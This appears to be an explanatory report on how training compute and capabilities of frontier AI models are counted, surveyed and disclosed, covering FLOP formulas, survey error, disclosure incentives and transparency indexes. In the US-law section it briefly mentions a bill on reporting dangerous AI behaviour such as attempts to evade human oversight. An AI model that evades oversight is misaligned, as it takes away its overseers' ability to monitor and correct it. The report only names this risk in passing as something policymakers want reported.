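# Government surveys and voluntary disclosure as sources of figures on frontier AI compute and capabilities

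## Training compute, capabilities and the ways a survey can be wrong

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. Because the totals are so large, they write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP means a one followed by 26 zeros. A model's capability is what it can do, which in practice means its performance on specified tasks under specified conditions.

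Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the day, hold the records needed to work out their models' training compute and capabilities. Governments, researchers and the public mostly lack these records, so they depend on answers to official questionnaires, what companies choose to publish, and outsiders' estimates. They also need a way to judge which of those figures to trust.

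Accurate figures for training compute matter partly because laws now use them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models whose providers have extra duties. A US executive order of October 2023 also set a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order. In 2025 the US Commerce Department included a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in an export rule for trained models, then withdrew the rule within months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, defends such thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, but the filter works only if the compute figures are roughly right.

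Forecasters rely on the same figures. The article cites research which found that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Any errors in those data points carry over into forecasts that extend the trend. They also affect national security planners, who want to know how soon a company or a rival state could build a model that helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

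### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this formula and credits it to two well-known papers on how models improve with scale, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier and uses 6.

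Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, the formula needs the number of active parameters, meaning those that each token uses. Using the total by mistake can greatly overstate the compute. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with 501.3 billion parameters in total, of which 23.4 billion are active, and 23.8 trillion training tokens. The active count gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total count gives 7.2 × 10^25, about 21 times as much, and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

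The other method starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The number of chips multiplied by the training time gives chip-hours, which a developer can read from its scheduling software. Peak speed is the chip's rated maximum, usually given in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips are idle much of the time while data moves between them.

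Even peak speed, which the manufacturer prints on a data sheet, can introduce errors, because the data sheet lists more than one figure. *It's All Training* (2026) takes the peak of Nvidia's H100 chip as 989.4 TFLOP/s, while *STORM* (2026), a paper on predicting how molecules bind, takes it as 1,979. The higher figure applies to a mode, not used in ordinary training, in which the chip skips zeros in the data. Using it would double an estimate of total compute, but it does not affect the result in *STORM*, which needs only the ratio between two chips' speeds and takes both from the same mode.

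### Both counts on one model

EngGPT2, an open-weight model that the Italian firm Engineering Group released in 2026, is a convenient test because the developer published every input to both formulas. It is a small model, far below the frontier. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, give 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens. For pre-training, the long main stage in which a model learns from bulk text, they report about 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, a peak speed of 312 TFLOP/s and an average utilisation of 21%. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

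From the model: 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP

From the hardware: 235,000 × 3,600 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.21 = 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The hardware count is 23% higher. Some of that gap is due to rounding, since the same report elsewhere gives the active share as 20.27% of 16 billion parameters, or about 3.2 billion, which reduces the gap to 14%. A multiplier slightly under 7 would close the rest, and that is well within the range in *Hugging Carbon*.

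The two estimates agree well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. The 21% is the "model FLOPs utilisation", which engineers calculate by multiplying the operations the model's design requires per token by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the chip's peak speed. It therefore already includes the operation count from the model side, and the hardware formula largely reproduces that count. The match shows that the tokens, hours and speeds plausibly belong to the same training run, but it would not expose a developer that had misstated the number of tokens and derived the other figures from it. The inputs an outsider could check separately are the chips and the hours, because those leave traces in purchase orders, cloud invoices and electricity bills.

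The 23% gap between the two formulas does not matter for this model. Ciarfaglia and colleagues add up all the stages of training, arrive at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and conclude that the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk do not apply. The threshold is about 175 times higher, so no plausible arithmetic error would change that conclusion. But if the same gap put a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP by one formula and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, the developer's choice of formula would determine whether the duties applied.

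One input is missing for a newer and larger model, Soofi S. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 3.2 billion active parameters and was trained on 26.68 trillion tokens, using about 253,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The first formula gives 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. (Including the parameters that convert tokens into numbers raises the active total to 3.6 billion and the result by an eighth.) To do this in the reported hours, each chip must have averaged about 560 TFLOP/s, which is 25% of the B200's peak of roughly 2,250. That utilisation is plausible, so the published figures are consistent with one another, but this check is not a second measurement.

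The two models used nearly the same number of chip-hours, but Soofi S used around ten times as much compute because its chips were much faster. A survey that collected chip-hours but not the type of chip would therefore show them as nearly equal.

Utilisation also varies within a single project. For EngGPT2 it averaged 21% in pre-training, 14% in the stage that taught the model to handle long documents and 8% in the stage after that. It stayed well below 10% in post-training, the final stage, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. An estimate based only on the project's 250,000 chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 40% throughout would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the true total.

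The first formula fits even less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one pass through the model to generate each attempt, another to compare it with a reference model, and then the usual training computation. By the accounting above, that makes about 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, and the calculation requires knowing how many tokens the model generated. Reflection AI reports more than 100 million attempts over four weeks on 10,500 chips, which is about 7 million chip-hours if all the chips ran throughout. With a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip and a utilisation of 5%, both chosen only for illustration, the campaign would have used 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3.3 × 10^24 for pre-training. The real number could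 easily be half or double that, but a figure that covers only pre-training may now leave out a large part of the compute.

Failed runs, experiments and generating synthetic training data use additional compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the final training runs of the Olmo 3 models at about 1.49 million chip-hours and the whole effort at about 13.2 million, on a mixture of chips. Laws differ on how much of such a total a developer must count.

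### Why capability is a different kind of quantity

Once training compute is defined, it has a true value, which is the number of operations the chips performed. A developer's figure may be close to that number or far from it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. The comparison is apt because the car has travelled a definite distance even if its odometer is faulty.

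Capability has no single measure. A score depends on which tasks the tester picks, how the tester words them, what tools the model may use and what counts as success. When Engineering Group compared EngGPT2 with its competitors, it tested every model under one standard set of generation settings, then retested models whose developers recommended different settings under those settings. Both scores are correct, but neither is the definitive figure for a model's capability in the way that 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP is for EngGPT2's training compute.

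An official also cannot tell from a model's training compute whether it can do a particular dangerous thing. The law journal article distinguishes the error in a model's predictions of text from its ability to complete real tasks. More training compute lowers the prediction error smoothly and tends to improve real abilities, but less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly right answers, and argue that a measure with partial credit would show gradual improvement. The article replies that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since what matters about a self-driving car, for example, is how often it crashes. Whichever side is right about scoring, a survey that collects only compute figures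 would still leave officials unable to tell which specific abilities a model has.

The relationship between training compute and capability also changes over time. The article cites estimates that better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the compute budget every nine months, so the same FLOP figure implies a more capable model each year. Post-training can also add a good deal of capability, often with comparatively little compute.

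Official statistics are aggregate figures that government bodies publish under rules on method, quality and confidentiality. Compute suits them because an agency can ask every developer for its total and publish the sum for the country. It can't add one model's score in biology to another's score in programming. The most it can publish about capabilities is how many models passed a given test, and that number depends mostly on which test is chosen.

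### Where the figures come from

Nearly all the figures in circulation come from four kinds of source, which differ mainly in what a company stands to gain or lose by its answer.

A compulsory survey is a government questionnaire that recipients must by law answer or face a penalty. The agency that runs it wants to describe an industry and usually publishes totals. A regulatory report is also compulsory, but it goes to a body that supervises the company and can act on what it reads. A survey agency would add a figure such as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to a national total, whereas a company that gives the same figure in a regulatory report is admitting that extra duties apply to it.

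Voluntary disclosure covers anything a company publishes or shares without being legally required to, from technical reports to remarks in interviews. It can be very detailed, as with EngGPT2, but companies decide what to include, and most include little about compute. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 entries for openly released models and found only two that fully met their criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run. Several others gave chip-hours or a budget without adequately explaining what the figure covered. These developers had already chosen to release their models' parameters, so disclosure for closed models is unlikely to be better.

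Outside estimates are figures that third parties work out from public evidence, usually by putting guesses for the missing inputs into one of the two formulas. Third parties have no reason to understate a figure to keep it below a reporting threshold, as a company might, but they cannot observe utilisation or unannounced training runs.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that developers have a strong incentive to game the compute figures they report to regulators when legal duties depend on those figures and the counting rules are loose. Without lying, a developer can leave out discarded training runs, or the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs trained the smaller one, and defend each omission. The paper proposes tighter rules and auditable, itemised reports, while still allowing reasonable estimates where exact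 records do not exist.

A statistical agency can remove a company's reason to give a convenient answer rather than an accurate one by promising to use the replies only for statistics. It will publish totals and averages, and it will not hand one company's reply to a regulator, a court or a competitor. In the United States, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 makes such promises legally binding. A developer whose two counts of training compute fall on either side of 10^25 can save itself a great deal of trouble by reporting the lower one to a regulator. Neither count has any consequence for it in a statistical survey, so it may as well give the one its engineers believe.

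There are reasons to doubt how far this argument from incentives goes. A company's lawyers have to believe that the promise will outlast a change of government. In a small industry, even a published total gives away confidential information, since each company can subtract its own figure and make a fair guess at its rivals'. The most serious difficulty is probably carelessness. A company that faces no consequences for its answers has less reason to get the arithmetic right than one dealing with a regulator that can demand documents and fine it for false statements. The promise should therefore help most with figures that a company already tracks for its own purposes, such as chip-hours, and least with figures that someone would have to calculate specially for the survey.

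### Five kinds of error

The Office of Management and Budget's *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006), which bind US federal agencies, contain statisticians' established terms for the ways a survey can go wrong.

Coverage error arises when the list of organisations to be surveyed does not match the population of interest. A survey of AI developers could miss a new company that the agency had never heard of, or a trading firm that the agency did not realise was training large models for itself. The agency could also count a training run twice if the developer and its cloud provider both reported it.

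Nonresponse error arises when some recipients skip a question or do not reply at all. If they differ from those who answer, the survey's results are skewed, which is called nonresponse bias.

Measurement error is the difference between a respondent's answer and the true value of what the agency asked for. The mistakes described above are all measurement errors, including the doubled peak speed and the parameter count that was 21 times too high.

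Processing error occurs after a reply arrives, when staff enter it, classify it, correct it or fill in missing answers. The EngGPT2 report gives the compute for each stage in TFLOP but the total in FLOP, so pre-training appears as 5.5 × 10^10 and, within a few lines, the whole project as 5.7 × 10^22. Both figures are correct, but staff who copied the first into a column headed FLOP would understate pre-training compute by a factor of a trillion.

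Sampling error arises by chance when an agency questions only some of a population. Opinion polls report it as "plus or minus three points". There are so few frontier developers that any sensible agency would question all of them, which would eliminate sampling error. But the margin of error published with an official statistic normally reflects little besides sampling error, so a survey of every developer could truthfully report a sampling margin of zero and still be badly wrong.

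To combine all this into one measure of accuracy, statisticians imagine repeating the survey many times and averaging the squared distance between its result and the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same with every repetition. Variance measures how much the results scatter from one repetition to the next. A larger sample reduces variance and does nothing about bias. For nonresponse, the bias in an average has a formula of its own:

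nonresponse bias = share not responding × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

A low response rate is therefore harmless if the silent resemble the rest, and a high one can mislead if they do not.

### Ten developers

Suppose a country has ten developers. One uses 120 units of compute a year and the other nine use 20 each, so the total is 300 units, the average is 30, and the largest developer uses 40% of the total. The government surveys all ten, and all but the largest reply accurately.

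The response rate is high, at 90%, but the replies add up to only 180 units, so the survey has missed 40% of the country's compute. In the formula, the share not responding is 0.1, the respondents' mean is 20 and the nonrespondent's is 120, which gives a bias of 0.1 × (20 − 120) = −10. The survey therefore gives an average of 20 instead of the true 30. A common correction is to scale up the total to allow for the missing tenth developer, but this raises it only to 200, because it counts the missing developer at the respondents' average.

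If one of the small developers had stayed silent instead, the response rate would still be 90% and the survey would have missed less than 7% of the total.

A cheaper survey would pick five of the ten developers at random. If all five answer accurately, the average is 40 in the half of possible samples that include the largest developer and 20 in the other half. These results average 30, so the estimate is unbiased, but its variance is 100. The full survey with one refusal has no variance and a bias of −10, which squares to 100, so the two designs have the same mean squared error. The single refusal therefore reduces accuracy as much as leaving a random half of the developers out of the survey. The designers of the random sample can also calculate and publish its error, whereas the refusal biases the result in the same direction every year.

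Individual errors also cancel out less when compute is concentrated in a few developers. If ten developers of equal size each misjudged their compute by a typical 20%, independently, the total would typically be off by about 6%. If one developer had 40% of the compute and the other nine shared the rest equally, the total would typically be off by about 9%. If all ten were off by 20% in the same direction, for example because they followed the same faulty guidance on utilisation, the total would also be off by 20%.

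The worst case is a survey list that omits the largest developer. All nine questionnaires sent out are returned, so the response rate is 100%, but the total is still 40% too low and the error can't be detected from the replies.

### When a low response requires an analysis

The Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to analyze nonresponse bias whenever response rates or other factors suggest that there may be some, though this rule fits the ten developers badly. Its guidelines call for an analysis if fewer than 80% of those surveyed respond, or if fewer than 70% answer a particular question. They also call for an evaluation of the survey's list if it covers less than 85% of the population. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a body of government statisticians, set up a group on nonresponse bias in 2016, and the committee's *Nonresponse Bias Subcommittee*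 describes the 80% analysis as a requirement for all federal surveys.

The ten-developer survey passes all of these tests if each company counts equally. Its response rate is 90%, and its list would cover 90% of the population even if it omitted the largest developer.

For surveys of businesses, the guidelines address this problem with a response rate weighted by size, so that each company counts in proportion to a measure such as its revenue or, in one of their examples, its coal production. Weighted by compute, the response rate in the example above is 60%, so the analysis is required. But this calculation needs the compute of the company that refused to supply it. The guidelines suggest using the total from an earlier period or from administrative records. Last year's total is a decent guide to this year's in the coal industry, but not where compute has been growing four- or fivefold a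 year. There, an agency would do better to weight by something it can observe without the company's help, such as chip purchases or electricity use.

### Checking the answers

A bias analysis deals with the companies that did not reply. Checking the replies that did arrive takes different tools. The simplest is a consistency check, which compares the answers on a form with one another and tests whether the parts add up to the total and whether each figure is within a believable range. The trillionfold unit error would fail at once. For compute, the natural check is to ask for parameters, tokens, chip-hours and chip type, run both formulas, and query any developer whose results differ by more than, say, a factor of two. This would catch a developer who had used total instead of active parameters, but it would miss errors that left the answers consistent with one another.

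In a re-interview, the agency asks a company the same questions again, preferably speaking to a different person. The Office of Management and Budget recommends this to guard against interviewers who invent answers, and statisticians also use it to see how consistent honest answers are. If a company's finance department and its engineers give figures that differ by half, the question is too vague or the records are poor. If the figures agree, they may still be wrong, because both groups may have copied the same number, such as 1,979 TFLOP/s, from the same data sheet.

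It also helps to check beforehand whether companies have the information, through what the guidelines call a response analysis survey. *It's All Training* gives an unusually thorough account of its compute. It includes every project-related job from the cluster's scheduling software, for a total of 16,044 chip-hours, of which 6,144.6 went into producing the final dataset. But utilisation was not tracked for every job, so the paper assumes 20%. A questionnaire that required a utilisation figure would have received a guess.

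A record check needs such a log, so that someone can compare the survey answer with an independent record of the same quantity. It is the only one of these methods that tests an answer against something other than the respondent's word. The guidelines recommend validation studies of this kind for any new, previously unvalidated data collection, which would include a first survey of AI developers. Finding an independent record is difficult. If a developer computes its answer from its scheduling log and then shows the checker the same log, the comparison will catch arithmetic errors but not jobs that were never logged. A cloud provider's invoices or an electricity meter would be a better test, because someone other than the developer keeps them. However, they record money and kilowatt-hours, and converting those into FLOP requires knowing what the chips were doing and how efficiently they did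 it.

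## What developers disclose by choice

Developers do not release their scheduling logs, so most public figures on frontier models start from something that a developer chose to publish. One such document is the model card, a short description that accompanies a model and covers its intended uses, its test results and sometimes its training. A system card is longer and covers the finished product, including its safety tests and safeguards. A technical report resembles a research paper on how the developer built the model, and is the most likely place to find a compute figure. Other figures appear in blog posts, interviews and replies to researchers.

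A developer can change what it discloses from one model to the next. Meta's technical report for Llama 3.1 gives a pre-training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, although Islam and Zaman point out that it does not explain how Meta measured or estimated the figure. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It disclosed a total of 7.38 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours, which covers more than one model. At the H100's peak of 989.4 TFLOP/s, this comes to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole family assuming 20% utilisation, or 1.1 × 10^25 assuming 40%. Meta also reported 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, but it apparently calculated the energy from the chips' rated power. If so, the emissions figure adds no information about compute beyond the chip-hours.

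### Scoring the companies

Wan and colleagues' index is the most systematic attempt to record what developers publish. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have run it since 2023, and the latest edition came out in December 2025. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. Of these, 34 cover the inputs to a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover how people use it.

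The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on themselves. For six others that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents and wrote the reports themselves. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Each company could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Companies earn points for publishing information, and nobody checks whether the information is true.

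The average score was about 41. IBM came top with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, shared last place with 14. Companies did much worse on the nine compute indicators, which cover the compute, hardware, energy and water behind a model:

| Compute indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM, Writer |
| 44% | DeepSeek |
| 22% | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 11% | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
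| 0% | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The average is 26%, but it falls to 12% without IBM and Writer, the only two companies that disclosed the compute used for their final training run. Each of the four companies at 11% earned its one point by naming itself as the owner of the computers.

IBM and Writer are also far from the frontier. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million. Wan and colleagues compared their scores with training compute estimates that Epoch AI, a research group, derives from public evidence. They found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

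### Whether disclosure is declining

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall is due to changes in the index. The researchers added 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept only nine unchanged, and they deliberately made several of them stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, states that 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Companies that report on themselves score about twice as high as the rest, partly because they can reveal information that a search would not find, so lower participation reduces the average even if no company removes anything it has published.

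Changes in individual answers are better evidence. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, and in 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named none in 2025. Meta went from giving the number and type of its chips to giving only the type and the hours. These are only three cases, but in each the company disclosed less about compute than it had before.

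Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing indicators by applying the same 24, all concerning pre-training, to 41 releases from 17 model families. They compared consecutive releases within a family 24 times. The later release scored lower in 11 comparisons, higher in six and the same in seven. DeepSeek's models scored 6 out of 24 three times in a row, then 5, 4 and 3. On the four compute indicators, later releases gained credit six times, lost it ten times and stayed the same in the other 80 of 96 cases, so the counts support only a slight decline.

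A lost point can overstate the decline in disclosure. Islam and Zaman carried earlier documentation forward only if the developer stated that it still applied, and older models have had longer to accumulate documents. The open-source model OLMo 3 lost the point for final-run compute that OLMo 2 had earned, yet *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives OLMo 3's chip-hours in detail. Islam and Zaman's study also excluded closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and generally required a technical report, which probably favoured better-documented models.

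### Which models have a compute figure

The best recent count of closed models with missing training compute figures is in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts. The audit covers 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. Training compute was missing for 19 of the closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample, but was present for all the open-weight systems.

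Costa counts a value as "present" even if the developer did not disclose it. Most of the values come from Epoch AI and from Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch's series, so many are outside estimates. Costa's results are therefore compatible with those of Islam and Zaman, who found that none of their 27 open-weight releases met the criterion for disclosing final-run compute. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and developers also gave the size of the training data for 23 of those 27 releases. Multiplying the parameter count by the size of the training data, and then by six, gives a compute figure that the developer never published.

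Developers of closed models usually disclose neither number. Companies increasingly sell access through an API, an interface that returns a model's answers without exposing its parameters. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), reporting on Stanford's annual AI Index, describes API access as the most common form of release among the models tracked in 2025. Wan and colleagues gave Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic model information, which includes size.

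Costa stresses that the 62 systems are a selected sample, not a census. Costa chose them partly because they had the records needed to relate compute to capability. The capability measure came from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. In the sample, 43 systems have a compute value, 26 have a METR measurement and seven have both, which accounts for all 62. All 26 METR measurements are for closed systems, so an open-weight model without a compute value seems to have had little chance of being included. If so, the fact that all 35 open-weight models in the sample have one is almost no evidence about open-weight models in general.

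The finding on closed systems is more reliable, because METR had no reason to choose models based on whether their compute was recorded. Of the 26 closed systems it measured, 19 have no compute value. Some values may be missing in 2026 because outside estimators need time to work on a new model. But the low scores that Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suggest that most of the missing values will not be filled in later.

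### What silence does to a trend

Costa argues that developers are unlikely to withhold compute figures at random, because whether a figure exists depends on the developer, on whether the model is open and on the year of release. All three are also related to how much compute the model used. If developers did withhold figures at random, the published ones would still describe the whole industry, but less precisely.

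If a leading developer stops publishing its compute figures, estimates of growth can be too low. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, from 1 unit to 5, 25 and 125, and a smaller rival uses a tenth as much each year. The rival publishes its figure every year, but the leader stops after the second. The largest published figures for the four years are then 1, 5, 2.5 and 12.5. An analyst who fits the usual straight line to the logarithms of these figures will conclude that compute is doubling each year. The largest published figure is also too low by a factor of ten in the fourth year.

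If the leader and its rival grow at the same pace, using only the rival's figures would give the right growth rate, because the rival published throughout, but the level would still be a tenth of the leader's. The published figures don't show whether the two do grow at the same pace. If the leader had stopped growing when it stopped publishing, the rival's figures would be the same, and the trend would be too high instead of too low.

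Nonresponse bias depends on the share of figures that are missing and on how far they differ from the published ones. Audits like Costa's can measure the share but not the difference. For now, the difference has to come from outside estimates, which are least certain for the companies that publish least.

### Why silence should not last

According to a well-known argument, companies should disclose everything even without a law. Suppose that each company has a quality worth between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and can prove it to buyers at no cost. Buyers will offer a silent company the average, 0.5, so every company worth more than that discloses. The companies still silent are now worth 0.25 on average, so buyers lower their offer and every company worth more than 0.25 discloses too. This continues until only the worst company has any reason to stay silent. Economists call this process unraveling,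 and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces it to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

Unraveling can stop early if disclosure costs something. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a general condition for where it stops: buyers pay a silent company the average value of all the companies that choose silence at that price. Let the cost be *c* and let *t* be the value at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The silent companies are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so they are worth *t*/2 on average. A company at the threshold gets *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it does not, so:

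t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

When disclosure costs *c*, every company worth less than 2*c* stays silent, and buyers value a silent company at *c*. A modest cost can therefore keep a large part of an industry from disclosing. At a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of companies stay silent. At 0.3, the bottom 60% do, and from 0.5 upwards no company discloses.

Dye argued in 1985 that companies can also stay silent because buyers may not know whether they have the information, so a company with bad news can pass for one with no news. This explanation fits chip-hours poorly, because it is hard to believe that a frontier developer doesn't know how many it has used.

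### Why the largest developers stay silent

In the model with a fixed cost, the silent companies are always the worst ones. If a large training run is a mark of quality, the developers with the least compute should be the quiet ones, whereas in AI it is often those with the most. (How much they have is itself an outside estimate, but few people doubt that OpenAI and Google train larger models than IBM.)

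One explanation is that disclosure costs the leaders more. Bertomeu and colleagues allow the cost to vary with a company's value, and a simple case shows what this can do. Suppose that disclosure is free for most companies but ruinous for the top eighth, who have secrets worth copying. The leaders stay silent, which raises the average value of silence, and this gives weak companies somewhere to hide. The threshold solves:

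t = (t²/2 + 15/128) / (t + 1/8), which gives t = 3/8

The bottom three-eighths and the top eighth of companies are now silent, and only the middle half disclose. Buyers cannot tell the strongest silent companies from the weakest, so they pay each one 0.375, which is the total value of the silent companies divided by their share of the industry. This is closer to the record in AI, where OpenAI discloses no more about compute than Midjourney, a far smaller company.

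Companies say that disclosure would harm them. Anthropic says publicly that the information is proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google told the index's researchers that compute figures, combined with parameters and a summary of the training data, could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Google is right that the figures can be combined, since anyone who knows two of compute, parameters and training tokens can work out the third. But Google publishes neither parameters nor training tokens for its flagship model, so a compute figure would reveal only the product of the two. The index also accepts a figure rounded to one significant digit. Google's reason is a better argument against publishing all three figures than against publishing one.

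A simpler explanation is that customers don't care about compute figures. The argument for unraveling assumes an audience that pays less when a company discloses nothing, but a customer choosing a model can try it out instead of asking how many operations went into it. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published capability evaluations, which help to sell the product, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk of using a model, earned about five times as many points for disclosing inputs as the others did. If nobody rewards a company for publishing a compute figure, even a tiny drawback is enough to deter it, and a regulatory threshold such as 10^25 FLOP gives any company close to it another reason not to publish.

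Retired models could help show whether developers withhold compute figures out of secrecy or indifference. A frontier developer's secrets lose value quickly, so if secrecy were the main obstacle, companies could publish the compute of models they had retired. If they still don't, indifference is the more likely reason. Both probably contribute, and in either case the published figures are a poor guide to the frontier.

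### What voluntary disclosure does well

Even so, the best-documented public compute figures come from voluntary disclosure. A developer can publish figures on the day it releases a model, whereas the index took a year to produce and did not score the flagship models of May 2025 until December. Voluntary figures can also include detail that a questionnaire might not cover. Engineering Group published utilisation for each stage of training EngGPT2. IBM split the $10 million for its Granite model into $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. The final run therefore took a fifth of IBM's spending, whereas Wan and colleagues estimate from Writer's figures that Writer spent about 80% on its final run. Because the share varies so much, the cost of one company's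 final run is not a reliable basis for estimating another's total.

These figures are also public, so anyone can put them into the two formulas and see whether they agree, whereas only the agency can do that with a confidential survey. A former employee or a rival might expose a developer that invents a number, and anyone can check the parameter count of an open-weight model. These checks are much weaker for closed models, because outsiders have little to compare a compute figure with. They also work only against false statements, which may give companies one more reason to disclose nothing.

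Public pressure can produce new figures. In 2024, when the index's researchers first asked companies to report on themselves, every company being scored for the second time published something new, and several revealed their training FLOP for the first time. The effect did not last, and participation dropped a year later. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from being near the top.

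### What US law requires

According to an explainer by the news outlet CNA, no US federal law was aimed specifically at frontier developers as of September 2026. There was also no broad duty to tell the public about alarming new capabilities or dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, so a company that discovers such behaviour in testing may be free not to disclose it.

Some general laws apply to AI developers. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices, which could include misrepresenting the safety of its models. This makes a company legally accountable for its statements about itself but does not generally require it to make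 any. None of the duties CNA lists requires a company to publish its training compute.

California goes further than federal law and requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess certain catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In June 2025, an expert group convened at the governor's request had published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which described "systemic opacity in key areas" and recommended that the state combine disclosure requirements with independent checks. Rishi Bommasani also leads the transparency index, so the report and the index are not wholly separate evidence of opacity. In Congress, one bill would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and another proposal would let the Commerce Secretary seek evidence that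 companies are taking precautions. Neither had become law when CNA wrote.

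## Outside estimates of training compute

When a developer publishes no compute figure, the number people cite usually comes from Epoch AI. Its public database covered more than 3,700 machine learning models in November 2026, according to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's research overview. Some entries copy a developer's own figure, but many are estimates. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the database, describes three ways of making these estimates.

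Epoch prefers to count operations from a model's size and training data, because the hardware formula usually requires guessing utilisation. If a developer has described a model's layers without giving a total, Epoch adds up the operations layer by layer. It did this for the original transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, whose design underlies nearly all of today's language models. A prediction takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token. Epoch triples that to include the adjustment of the parameters, then multiplies by 25,000 tokens per batch and 300,000 batches, which gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. A similar count of parameters gives 210 million, close to the 213 million reported in the paper, so the method works well when the design is public.

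Hardware-based estimates start from what the developer has said about its chips. OpenAI reported that the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s to train. It did not give the number format, which affects the chip's peak speed, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the peak is 125 TFLOP/s. Assuming 30% utilisation as well, Epoch estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. An estimate can also use the training budget instead of chip-hours. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch inferred between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

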